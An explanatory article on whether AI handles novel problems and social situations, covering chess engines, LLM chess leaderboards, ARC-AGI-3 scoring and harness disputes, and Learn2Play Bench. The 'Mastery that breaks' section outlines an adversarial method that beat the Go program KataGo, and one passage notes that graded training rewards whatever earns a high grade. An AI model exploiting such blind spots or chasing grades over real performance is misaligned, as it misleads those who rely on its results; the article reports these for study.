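# The limits of current AI in unfamiliar problems and social situations

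## The claim and why it was believed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or playing chess. A long-standing claim holds that these systems excel at calculation, searching databases and games with fixed rules, especially chess, but struggle with radically new problems and with persuading, bargaining with and managing people. This was a fair description of AI in 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. It is harder to say whether it describes AI in 2026, partly because "AI" here covers at least three kinds of system.

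A calculator or a database runs a procedure that a programmer has already worked out, and if the procedure is right, it is right for every input. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet gave the example of a sorting program that someone has proved correct, which does not "generalize" to new lists because no list leaves any uncertainty. A specialized game engine does handle novelty, since nobody can work out all of chess in advance, but only within one game or a small family of games.

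General language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, come from a different line of research. Developers train them to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then train them further on conversations, code and problems with answers. Such a model can attempt almost any task that can be put into words, but without tools it is less reliable at arithmetic than a pocket calculator and far weaker at chess than a free engine on a phone. The most capable general models at any given time are called frontier models.

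A model becomes an agent when it works toward a goal in repeated steps, using tools and seeing the result of each step before the next. The software around the model, called the harness, controls what it sees, remembers and can do. The harness can greatly affect a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent with an OpenAI adapter that preserved its reasoning between calls, as Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

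The evidence for the two halves of the claim has usually come from different machines, with databases and engines supplying the successes and whatever general system existed at the time supplying the failures.

### How a chess engine works

A chess program contains the complete rules, so it can simulate moves before making one. It lists every legal move from the current position, then every legal reply to each, and so on, building a tree of possible positions. At some depth it stops and scores the positions it has reached with a formula that weighs material, king safety, pawn structure and many other factors. It then works back to the current position, giving each earlier position the value of its best branch if it is the program's turn, or of the branch worst for the program if it is the opponent's. The program plays the move with the highest value. Programmers call this minimax search.

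A computer can't search every possible game of chess. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 half-moves (one turn by one side), so there are roughly 35^80, or 10^123, possible games. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated 10^120 in 1950. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov examined perhaps two. In three minutes, Deep Blue could examine 3.6 × 10^10 positions, which is fewer than 35^7, so it could have searched every line not quite seven half-moves ahead.

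A program can look much further ahead with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Once it finds a reply that makes a move worse than another move it has already examined, it drops that move and skips the other replies. If it examines moves in the ideal order, it has to search only about the square root of the original number of positions, so it can look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of work. IBM's engineers added special chips and an evaluation formula with thousands of features, and Deep Blue won the six-game match by 3½ to 2½. Its predecessor, Deep Thought, searched about 700,000 positions a second and in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Much of the progress from Deep Thought to Deep Blue was a nearly 300-fold gain in speed.

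Later engines replaced the hand-written formula with a neural network. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned its evaluations by playing against itself. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) reached grandmaster-level play without search, using networks of up to 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). However, they trained these networks on 10 million games with 15 billion annotations that the engine Stockfish had produced by searching.

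This depends less on chess in particular than the claim suggests. After Deep Blue, some researchers took up general game playing, in which a program is given the rules of a game and has to play it. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that Monte Carlo tree search suited the task because it can judge a move by playing out many continuations, without rules of thumb about any one game. The book describes AlphaZero as less general than these programs, because people designed its input and output layers by hand, whereas a general game player generates them from the description of the rules. A machine could therefore handle a game that was new to it, as long as somebody supplied the rules in a form it could run.

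Lehrach and colleagues (2026), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, partly got around that proviso. They had a language model turn data about a game into program code, and a classical planner then searched for moves by running the code. They tested this combination on ten games, four of them invented for the study, and it matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine. The method works for games small enough to write down. Most unfamiliar problems, and nearly all dealings with people, lack several of the conditions that make search possible.

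| What search needs | Chess | An unfamiliar problem | A negotiation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | Complete and known | Partly or wholly undiscovered | Loose; the parties can change them |
| A list of moves | About 35 per turn | Finding the options is part of the work | Anything a person can say or do, walking out included |
| A view of the position | Full | Often partial | The other side's aims and limits are hidden |
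| Free trials | Millions a second | Each trial may cost time or money | Each trial changes the other side |
| A score for unfinished positions | Good formulas exist | Nobody may know what progress looks like | Depends on what the other side is thinking |
| A clear result | Win, loss or draw | Sometimes disputed | Partly visible only years later |

The bottom row distinguishes checkable tasks from open-ended ones. The result of a checkable task, such as a proof, a program or a game, can easily be marked right or wrong. An open-ended task has no fixed answer, and judging the result takes time, expertise or seeing its real-world consequences. Even a game can contain open-ended tasks. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites BASALT, a set of Minecraft tasks that have no reward function because their goals are hard to specify, so people have to compare the results. The old claim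 doesn't account for tasks that are entirely new but still checkable.

### Reasons for expecting a gap

The oldest reason is Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. The abilities to see and move evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and people use them without knowing how they work. Abstract reasoning is recent, slow and conscious, so people can write its steps down as a program. Social skill is also old and mostly unconscious, so extending the argument suggests that machines will learn to handle social situations long after they learn calculus.

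The puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet designed in 2019, show the same pattern. In each, the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few colored grids and apply it to a new one. Greg Kamradt, the president of the foundation that runs the test, told Scientific American in *AI's Achilles Heel* that AI failed to beat the first version for five years. The average person scored 66 percent on the second version. But Moravec's explanation concerns skills that a programmer has to spell out. A language model learns from what people have written, much of it about one another. How long ago a skill evolved should therefore matter less than whether it shows up in text, as arguing often does and noticing that a colleague has gone quiet rarely does.

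Chollet's own argument starts from a doubt about skill. Given enough training data, or enough work by programmers, one can buy skill at almost any single task, so a high score says little about what a system will do on the next one. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skill. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives the measure in a simple form:

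intelligence = speed of acquiring a skill ÷ (experience + prior knowledge + built-in structure)

The original version averages over a range of tasks, gives more credit for tasks that differ more from what the system has encountered, and expresses the quantities in terms of the lengths of computer programs. Suppose two systems with the same prior knowledge reach the same level at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after two million. They are equally skilled at the game, but the first scores far higher on the measure. A system whose developers had programmed in a strategy for the game would score almost nothing, however well it played. Chollet insists that a fair test has to be new to the developers as well as to the system.

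Chollet also ranked degrees of generalization. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by going through every possibility has none. Local generalization means handling new examples of a familiar kind, as when an image classifier recognizes a cat in a photograph it has not seen. Broad generalization means handling situations the designers could not foresee within a whole category of tasks, such as driving anywhere or making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new kinds of task, and he knew of it only in living things. In 2019 he thought even the most advanced AI had arguably not reached the broad level.

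His account predicts that a system performs worse as a task moves away from its training data, and that when it does learn something new, it needs much more experience than a person. The second prediction can be tested by counting actions, and it has already failed on one kind of task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions.

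Chollet's measure itself has also drawn objections. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that what people ordinarily mean by intelligence is just learning efficiently, though it accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence. A more practical objection is that an employer wants the work done and has no reason to care how much text the model was trained on. A system that scored poorly on the measure could still take over a great deal of work, as long as that work resembled something in its training data.

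Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argue that most of AI's famous victories in games came from systems tuned to a single game, according to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error over millions of simulated plays, tends to produce a system that is expert only in the scenarios it trained on, and changing the colors or positions on the screen can make it useless. Planning programs like chess engines are more flexible but need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games do not provide. Language models that seem to play well often depend on a software harness built for that one game.

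Popular Science reports in *Humans can still beat AI at video games* that one kind of learning agent may need four million keyboard interactions, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while a person usually works out new mechanics in under ten hours. Togelius and colleagues expect "almost certain failure" from a language model facing a game it has not seen. They propose testing whether an AI can win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on any of them, in about the time a person needs.

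This implies that an AI's performance will collapse whenever someone changes the game or removes the custom harness. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness shows that this was too strong as a claim about all unseen games. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are small two-dimensional puzzles, while a commercial game can last tens of hours and involve moving objects, hidden information and goals that the player has to guess. The test Togelius proposed is much harder, so success on ARC-AGI-3 does not show whether an AI would pass it.

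Togelius and colleagues make an exception for programming, which they treat as another game, with clear rules, defined goals and immediate feedback from testing. Another reason concerns how developers train their models. They give the model a problem whose answer can be checked automatically, let it make many attempts, and adjust it so that the reasoning behind the successful ones becomes more likely. Software tests may produce a result in seconds, while running a shop for a year produces one noisy result and leaves unclear which of many decisions caused it. Developers can have people or another model grade open-ended work, but then the training rewards whatever gets a high grade.

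On this account, AI should be best at tasks whose answers are easy to check, however new or difficult the tasks look to a person. A model might prove a new theorem before it can run a kiosk. This argument differs from Chollet's because it holds that distance from the training data matters little if the model can make thousands of attempts and a program can pick out the good one. AI's recent proofs of open conjectures fit this view better than they fit the old claim. The same reasoning applies to social tasks. Researchers can measure the effect of a short persuasive conversation by asking one survey question before and after it, which makes that kind of persuasion much closer to a checkable task than management is.

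The last reason is that people, unlike storms, react to being predicted. A customer who discovers that a shop's software gives a discount to anyone who complains will complain. People form a model of whoever is dealing with them, act on it, and may try to mislead. Chess opponents do this too, but a program using minimax can safely plan for the most damaging reply, because in chess one side's gain is the other's loss. In a negotiation both sides can gain, so a negotiator who always assumes the worst will miss deals that would have benefited both.

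Feedback from people is also slow and hard to interpret. A manager may learn in June that someone resigned because of a remark in January, or may never learn it. And trust depends on the order of events. A program can restart a simulated conversation ten thousand times, but a colleague who has caught a lie remembers it and reconsiders everything said earlier.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that language models lack a sense of self, a sense of others and any concern for the consequences of what they do. The essay also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in 2023 that a network trained to predict text learns more and more about people, including their hopes and motivations. Mitchell and Sutskever may be talking about different timescales. Written records contain a vast number of single conversations, but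 few complete histories of one person's dealings with the same group over several years and how they turned out.

If that is right, AI should do well in a short exchange with a stranger and worse as rivals, longer timespans and reputation become involved. Equal success in all these situations would be strong evidence against the idea that people are a special obstacle for AI.

### Mastery that breaks

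Even the successful half of the claim needs qualifying. In 2022 KataGo was among the strongest Go programs in the world and far better than any human, but that November researchers published a way to beat it. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on AI risk, describes the method as a predictable series of moves that exposed a blind spot and led KataGo into blunders no amateur would make. In the best-known version, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then slowly surrounds it, and KataGo responds too late. The attacking program was otherwise a poor player. A strong amateur learned the method and won with it without a computer's help. Two years later, engineers still had not made KataGo secure against attacks of this kind.

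The rules had not changed. KataGo had become superhuman by playing itself, and neither side in those games had any reason to try such a clumsy strategy. Because its training covered only the play of good opponents, KataGo was left vulnerable to a bad one.

General models have had more basic trouble with chess. The Spectator called the quality of play at an August 2025 exhibition tournament between leading models "woeful", and counted it as progress that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. That December, *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 50 models by their results against a weak opponent that chose its moves at random.

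The figures for 2026 are inconsistent. *ChessBench* (2026), a note written by a Claude model, reports July scores from the leaderboard of the same name. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.915. The score is the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move, so up to 8.5 percent of its games contained an illegal move. The note also says that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its rate of legal play from 8 to 73 percent, and concludes that language models cannot keep track of the board.

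A separate leaderboard, ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, shows much higher rates of legal moves. Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, made a legal move on the first attempt 99.8 percent of the time at its medium setting. GPT-6 Astra managed 99.5 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 98.2 percent, both at their high settings. Every Claude Opus model in the table, including those from 2024, scored at least 85 percent, so the figure of 8 percent probably reflects one test setup more than the model. ChessBenchLLM gives each model the current position in two notations and the full list of earlier moves, and allows one retry after an illegal move before the game is lost.

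If a game lasts forty moves and errors are independent, a model that makes legal moves 99.8 percent of the time will still attempt an illegal one in about one game in thirteen. At 98.2 percent, it will do so in about half of all games. People who know the rules seldom do this. Yet the improvement since GPT-4 is hard to reconcile with a permanent inability to follow the board. That model, from March 2023, made legal moves only 86.9 percent of the time and rated below a program that picks legal moves at random.

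Playing strength is harder to measure. ChessBenchLLM rates Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, based on 13 games. That is roughly 2130 on the scale of the international chess federation, where grandmasters start at 2500. An older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a rating of 2178 in the same table, 1149 in *ChessBench*, and 1511 on the LLM Chess board in May 2026, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. GPT-5.5 led the LLM Chess board with 1532, but ChessBenchLLM rates it at 464 at the same medium setting, only just above the random mover. The boards use different scales, but that cannot explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro scores almost 670 points higher on ChessBenchLLM than on LLM Chess while GPT-5.5 scores almost 1,070 points lower. Differences in what the harness shows the model and how it handles errors must account for much of this.

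The maker of ChessBenchLLM also expects the models to do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding a systematic weakness and returning to it, as KataGo's opponents did.

### Degrees of novelty and of social difficulty

"New" can mean several things, and chess has examples of nearly all of them. The mildest is a new instance of a familiar task. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 computer-generated positions that appear nowhere else, each with one best move. In December 2025, every frontier model found the best move in fewer than 40 percent of them. Five human players tried 20 puzzles each. The top two solved 75 percent and the weakest solved 40 percent, so the puzzles were hard for people too.

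New rules are a larger step, because the system has to learn how an unfamiliar game or tool works, with or without instructions, before it can do well. Under changed conditions, the task stays the same but something the system relied on changes. For example, the screen has a new layout, a tool stops working, or an opponent plays sensibly. The largest step is to an undefined problem, where nobody has settled what would count as a solution, such as inventing a game that people will still want to play in a century.

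A system that passes a test of one of these steps may fail a test of another that looks easier. General game players could handle new rules at a time when KataGo, a much stronger program, could not handle unusual play under the rules it had trained on.

Social tasks can also be ranked by difficulty. The easiest is a single conversation with one person, after which the two need never meet again. A group is harder because its members want different things, so what pleases one may displease another, and they can tell each other what they heard. The hardest is a lasting role among people, such as manager, shopkeeper or colleague. Someone in that role has to keep earlier promises and deal with regulars who have learned what they can get away with. Much of the work also consists of undefined problems, such as deciding which complaint to take seriously, what to stop selling and whom to believe.

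## Puzzle games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how AI systems cope with new rules when nobody explains them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which also runs Chollet's earlier grid puzzles, released it on March 25, 2026. It consists of 135 small computer games that the foundation's designers made for it. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to learn by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning.

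### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares, each in one of 16 colors, and responds with one action. Depending on the game, the options include up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any square. The game then shows the next grid, or a short series of grids if something moves across the screen. Nothing changes while the player thinks. A language model receives the grid as text, with a short prompt telling it that it is playing a game and should win.

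The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), names four abilities that the games require. Exploration means acting to get information. Modeling means turning what one has seen into an account of the game that predicts what will happen next. Goal-setting means working out which situation to aim for, with very little feedback. Planning and execution, the only one of the four that a chess program needs, means finding a series of actions that leads to that situation and changing it when something unexpected happens.

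The designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of everyday things and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, gravity and things that act on purpose. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To keep games from resembling one another, the foundation checked whether a single program could solve two of them at half the length of two separate programs. If it could, the games were too similar. The foundation also required that a million random actions not be enough to beat any level after the first.

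Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models. These games are only semi-private, because the models run on their developers' servers and there is a small risk of a leak. The foundation keeps the last 55 fully private for a prize competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public set should help less with them. The foundation leaves public-set scores off its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying human moves.

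The foundation is cautious because it believes that frontier models have trained, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in the first two ARC tests. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC code for turning numbers into colors, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's launch statement, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The foundation did not find that an ordinary person can solve all of the games, although the human score might suggest it.

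The technical paper describes testing 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, who came to a testing center in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. About ten people tried each game, and each person had one attempt, no instructions and roughly 20 minutes. A game qualified for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. The 100 percent figure therefore means that at least two people solved each game, usually different people for different games.

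ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. All ten players solved the game r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35 and two of 12 solved sp80. Over all 25 games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. They probably did worse on the hidden games, which are harder.

An AI's percentage measures something else. The scoring formula compares the number of actions the AI took on a level with a human baseline:

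level score = min(1.15, *h* ÷ *a*)²

Here *a* is the AI's number of actions and *h* is the median number among the people who completed that level. If *h* is 20 and the AI takes 25 actions, the ratio *h*/*a* is 0.8 and the level score is 0.8², or 64 percent. With 40 actions the AI would score 25 percent. The foundation cuts the attempt off at 100 actions, five times the median.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels, scores 64 percent on the fourth and never finishes the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.64) ÷ 15, or 57 percent, for the game. A further rule caps each game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, so that speed on easy levels cannot make up for failing a hard one. The final score is the average over all games.

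This makes low scores easy to misread. A model that solved every level but needed three times as many actions as the median player would score only 11 percent. The forum post *momom2's shortform* objects that the formula squares the penalty for no good reason and that the baseline is close to optimal play in some games and far from it in others. The formula penalizes people too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

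Until April 14, 2026, the foundation used a stricter baseline, comparing the AI with the second-best player on each level. It switched to the median player because one lucky early choice could set a record that good reasoning could not match. According to ARC Prize, this change and a higher cap on level scores together raised both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point.

### From under 1 percent to 100 percent in eight months

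The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, while the second kind keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The standard-harness scores for the models after GPT-6 Astra come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | 0.5% | – |
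| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The early rows are not strictly comparable with the rest. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation rewrote the prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, to invite models to carry notes forward, and did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. But the new prompt is unlikely to account for much of the rise from under 1 percent to over 60 percent.

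ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from May. The most common failure was that a model saw what a key did but could not turn this into a rule. In one game, Opus 4.7 found that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to rotate the container first and then pour to copy the pattern in the corner.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 played one game as if it were Breakout, and in others it tried to match the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The models sometimes won without understanding why. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. It kept a version of this theory on the second level, where the theory no longer worked, and never recovered.

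Chollet's 2019 account of intelligence suggests that systems that rely on their training data would fail in these ways. These failures were much less of an obstacle by late July, when Opus 5 solved five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections on its own.

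By November three companies had models above 97 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 percent. Smaller and cheaper models on the same list still scored poorly, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8 percent in October and a fast version of DeepSeek V4.1 at 5.8 percent. Both do well on the older grid puzzles. Haiku 5.5 scored 89 percent on the first version and 61 percent on the second.

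### How Astra played

When Astra plays, it chooses which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. ARC Prize found that it wrote them in a shorthand it made up for each game. In a game of rotating and extending parts, one note began "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which recorded the level and the position of a rotating hub. A plan in the same game read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to the parts colored 8 and 10. Other notes recorded which square to click for each operation, or where the player stood, which way it faced and whether it was carrying anything.

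The grid has 4,096 squares, most of which do not matter at any given moment. A line of this shorthand records only the few quantities that matter, so the model can plan by changing those instead of representing the whole grid. The foundation had seen other models do something similar, but considered Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

The foundation also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program to find a way through. It added the rules of combat, then a model of how the guards moved, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Lehrach and colleagues had paired their language model with a ready-made planner, whereas Astra wrote both the model of the game and the search. Once it has written both, an unfamiliar game becomes the kind of problem that computers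 have handled well since Deep Blue. The foundation warns against comparing these runs with the human results, because the people in its tests had no computer to program.

The comparison with people comes from runs without such tools, in the harness that keeps the model's reasoning. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. Before launch, the foundation had expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more actions than a person, so action efficiency would still distinguish AI from people. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a frontier model plays about as efficiently as a person once it has figured out how a game works.

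The measure counts only moves that affect the game, so reasoning of any length and note-taking don't add to the count. The human players had a time limit and earned $5 for each game they solved, so it made sense for them to press a key and see what happened. Some of Astra's advantage may reflect this difference. Still, the action count measures experience of the game, so the result is evidence against Chollet's prediction.

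### The dispute over memory

The foundation at first refused to use any special harness for official scores. It argued in its technical paper that a general system should not need outside help designed for the task, and it had evidence that such help can make scores misleading. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game they had not seen, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. A score obtained with a harness partly measures how much its designers happened to anticipate.

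In July, OpenAI objected that the standard harness was not neutral either. The company had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on small puzzles when it had helped solve open problems in mathematics and had beaten a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game newer than its training data. It found two causes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. That is room for about 42 grids of 4,096 squares each, while a single late level can take a person 50 actions.

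OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. It still scored below the 48 percent that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, but that gap is far smaller than the one between 7.8 and 100.

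Chollet accepted much of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowing general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for each company could make comparisons uneven, but thought this acceptable if the foundation reported settings and costs clearly. The foundation has published both kinds of score since September.

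The argument resumed over Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system scored 99.9 percent, whereas OpenAI sells a model. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The comparison should be either Astra's 62.7 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, or Astra's 99.9 percent with the roughly 30 percent that OpenAI estimated for Sol. The Hacker News commenter intenex quotes that estimate from OpenAI's own scorecard.

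The published figures also varied a little, but not in ways that affect the argument. OpenAI's draft for the press gave 98.6 percent, which matches Astra's score at the highest reasoning setting, while its live post gave 99.99 percent. Chollet wrote 66 percent for the standard harness, while the foundation's table lists 62.7 percent.

The obvious reply to TNW is that people also keep their memories between moves. Those tested at the San Francisco center could remember why they had pressed each key. The adapter, unlike the Duke harness, contains no ideas about how to play, so it cannot have given Astra any hints. It lets Astra keep its memory between moves, which nobody would call outside help for a person. The 99.9 percent figure is therefore the better measure of whether an AI system can solve an unfamiliar game as well as a person can.

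The standard score is useful for comparing companies, but it also reveals a weakness, since even Astra, with its careful shorthand, lost more than a third of the available points when it had to rely on what it had chosen to write down. Raising the reasoning setting helped much less than keeping the record. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, 34 points more than in the standard harness with reasoning at maximum.

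*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the foundation's prize competition that also relied on written records. The system ran an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a single graphics card, and had nine hours to play without an internet connection. Its agents test ideas about a game in short bursts of actions, then save the confirmed rules, the rejected ones and any reusable code in files. It scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many design and training choices together rather than any single one. Because the system was built for these games, its score is little evidence of how the same model would handle a different kind of task.

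### What a game costs

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. Its best run in the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. The foundation paid its human testers $115 a session, and they tried about nine games in each, which comes to about $12.78 a game before bonuses. By this estimate, Astra's best run cost about 27 times as much per game as a human tester.

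The comparison somewhat favors the people, because it counts their failures at the same price as their successes. If they solved 42 percent of the games they tried, as they did on the public set, each solved game cost about $35 including the bonus. Astra would then cost around ten times as much. The foundation also calculated that the electricity a human brain would use costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, though hiring a person costs far more.

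Runs at lower reasoning settings sometimes cost more. In the standard harness, Astra cost $48,090 at medium reasoning, almost twice as much as at the maximum setting, and its score of 38.6 percent was much worse. Presumably a model that has not understood a game keeps making moves until the test stops it, and every move costs money.

### Fixed rules and fixed goals

OpenAI presented Astra's score as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, disagreed. It called the result a major milestone and meaningful progress toward generalization, but pointed out that the games have deterministic mechanics (the same action in the same situation always has the same effect) and closed-ended goals (somebody decided in advance what counts as winning).

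ARC-AGI-3 leaves out much of what makes unfamiliar problems hard. Players have to discover the goal, but every game has one, and moving on to the next level confirms that they have reached it. The controls are only a few keys. Players can think for as long as they want and restart a level if it goes badly. Someone trying to find out why a company is losing customers has none of these advantages, and may be wrong about which problem needs solving.

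The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, took a similar view on the day of the release. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) called the system impressive. Marcus also felt vindicated, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra's shorthand amounts to one. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected the best results where answers can be verified and many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that OpenAI had disclosed little about how Astra works, which makes it hard to judge how far its training had prepared it for games of this kind.

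The results cannot settle whether Marcus is right about open-ended tasks, because a program can check success in every ARC-AGI-3 game. They are strong evidence against the idea that unfamiliar rules alone defeat AI. They are compatible with the other explanation for a gap, that models do well wherever a program can check the result. The foundation is developing a fourth test, which it hopes to release in early 2027. Faisal says it will include tasks that require new ideas, where a player cannot succeed just by working out what a designer had in mind.

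## Learning by trial and coping with changed conditions

Success is seldom as clear in real problems as in an ARC-AGI-3 game, and the rules may change without notice. A cook can taste a new dish but has to guess whether it could have been better. An office worker may find on Monday that a program no longer works as it did on Friday. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested language models in situations like these. One had the models play strange games repeatedly, and the other gave them ordinary computer tasks with one hidden change.

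### Games that contradict common sense

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with hidden rules that are unfamiliar or go against common sense. In SynergyCorp, an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. In Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and works out his tastes from what he accepts and refuses. In Haunted Inn, the player discovers guests' taboos about rooms and neighbors by trying different arrangements.

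At each turn the player reads a description of the situation and a list of permitted actions, then picks one. The games are deterministic, like those of ARC-AGI-3. Each play-through, or episode, ends with a score, and then the player starts again. The player gets five episodes in fifteen of the games and ten in five harder ones. Nobody retrains the model between episodes, so it can improve only by using what it has kept from earlier ones.

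Knowledge of the world helps little in ARC-AGI-3, and in some of these games it does harm. A model that relies on what it has read about offices will expect hard work to lead to promotion, and it will never be promoted. Li and colleagues chose rules that contradict common knowledge because a model that improves at a familiar game may only be recalling what it already knew.

The researchers converted each score to a percentage of a reference score to put the games on one scale. In 14 games the reference is the best possible result, and in the other six it is an estimate or a partly proven value. They then calculated four measures. Suppose a player scores 20, 40, 30, 60 and 50 in five episodes.

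- The peak is the best score, 60.
- The mean is the average of all five, 40.
- The learning gain is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few. With five episodes the researchers take two from each end, which gives 55 − 30 = 25. With ten they take three.
- The learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores. If *t* is the number of the episode, it equals the sum of (*t* − 3)(score − 40) divided by the sum of (*t* − 3)². Here that is 80 ÷ 10, or 8 points per episode.

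A player who scored 100 every time would have a gain and a slope of zero, so these two measures mean little without the peak and the mean. Each agent played every game in three separate runs. The researchers averaged the runs and gave each of the five hard games triple weight.

| Player | Peak | Mean | Gain | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
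| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| Top three students | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 | 5.54 |
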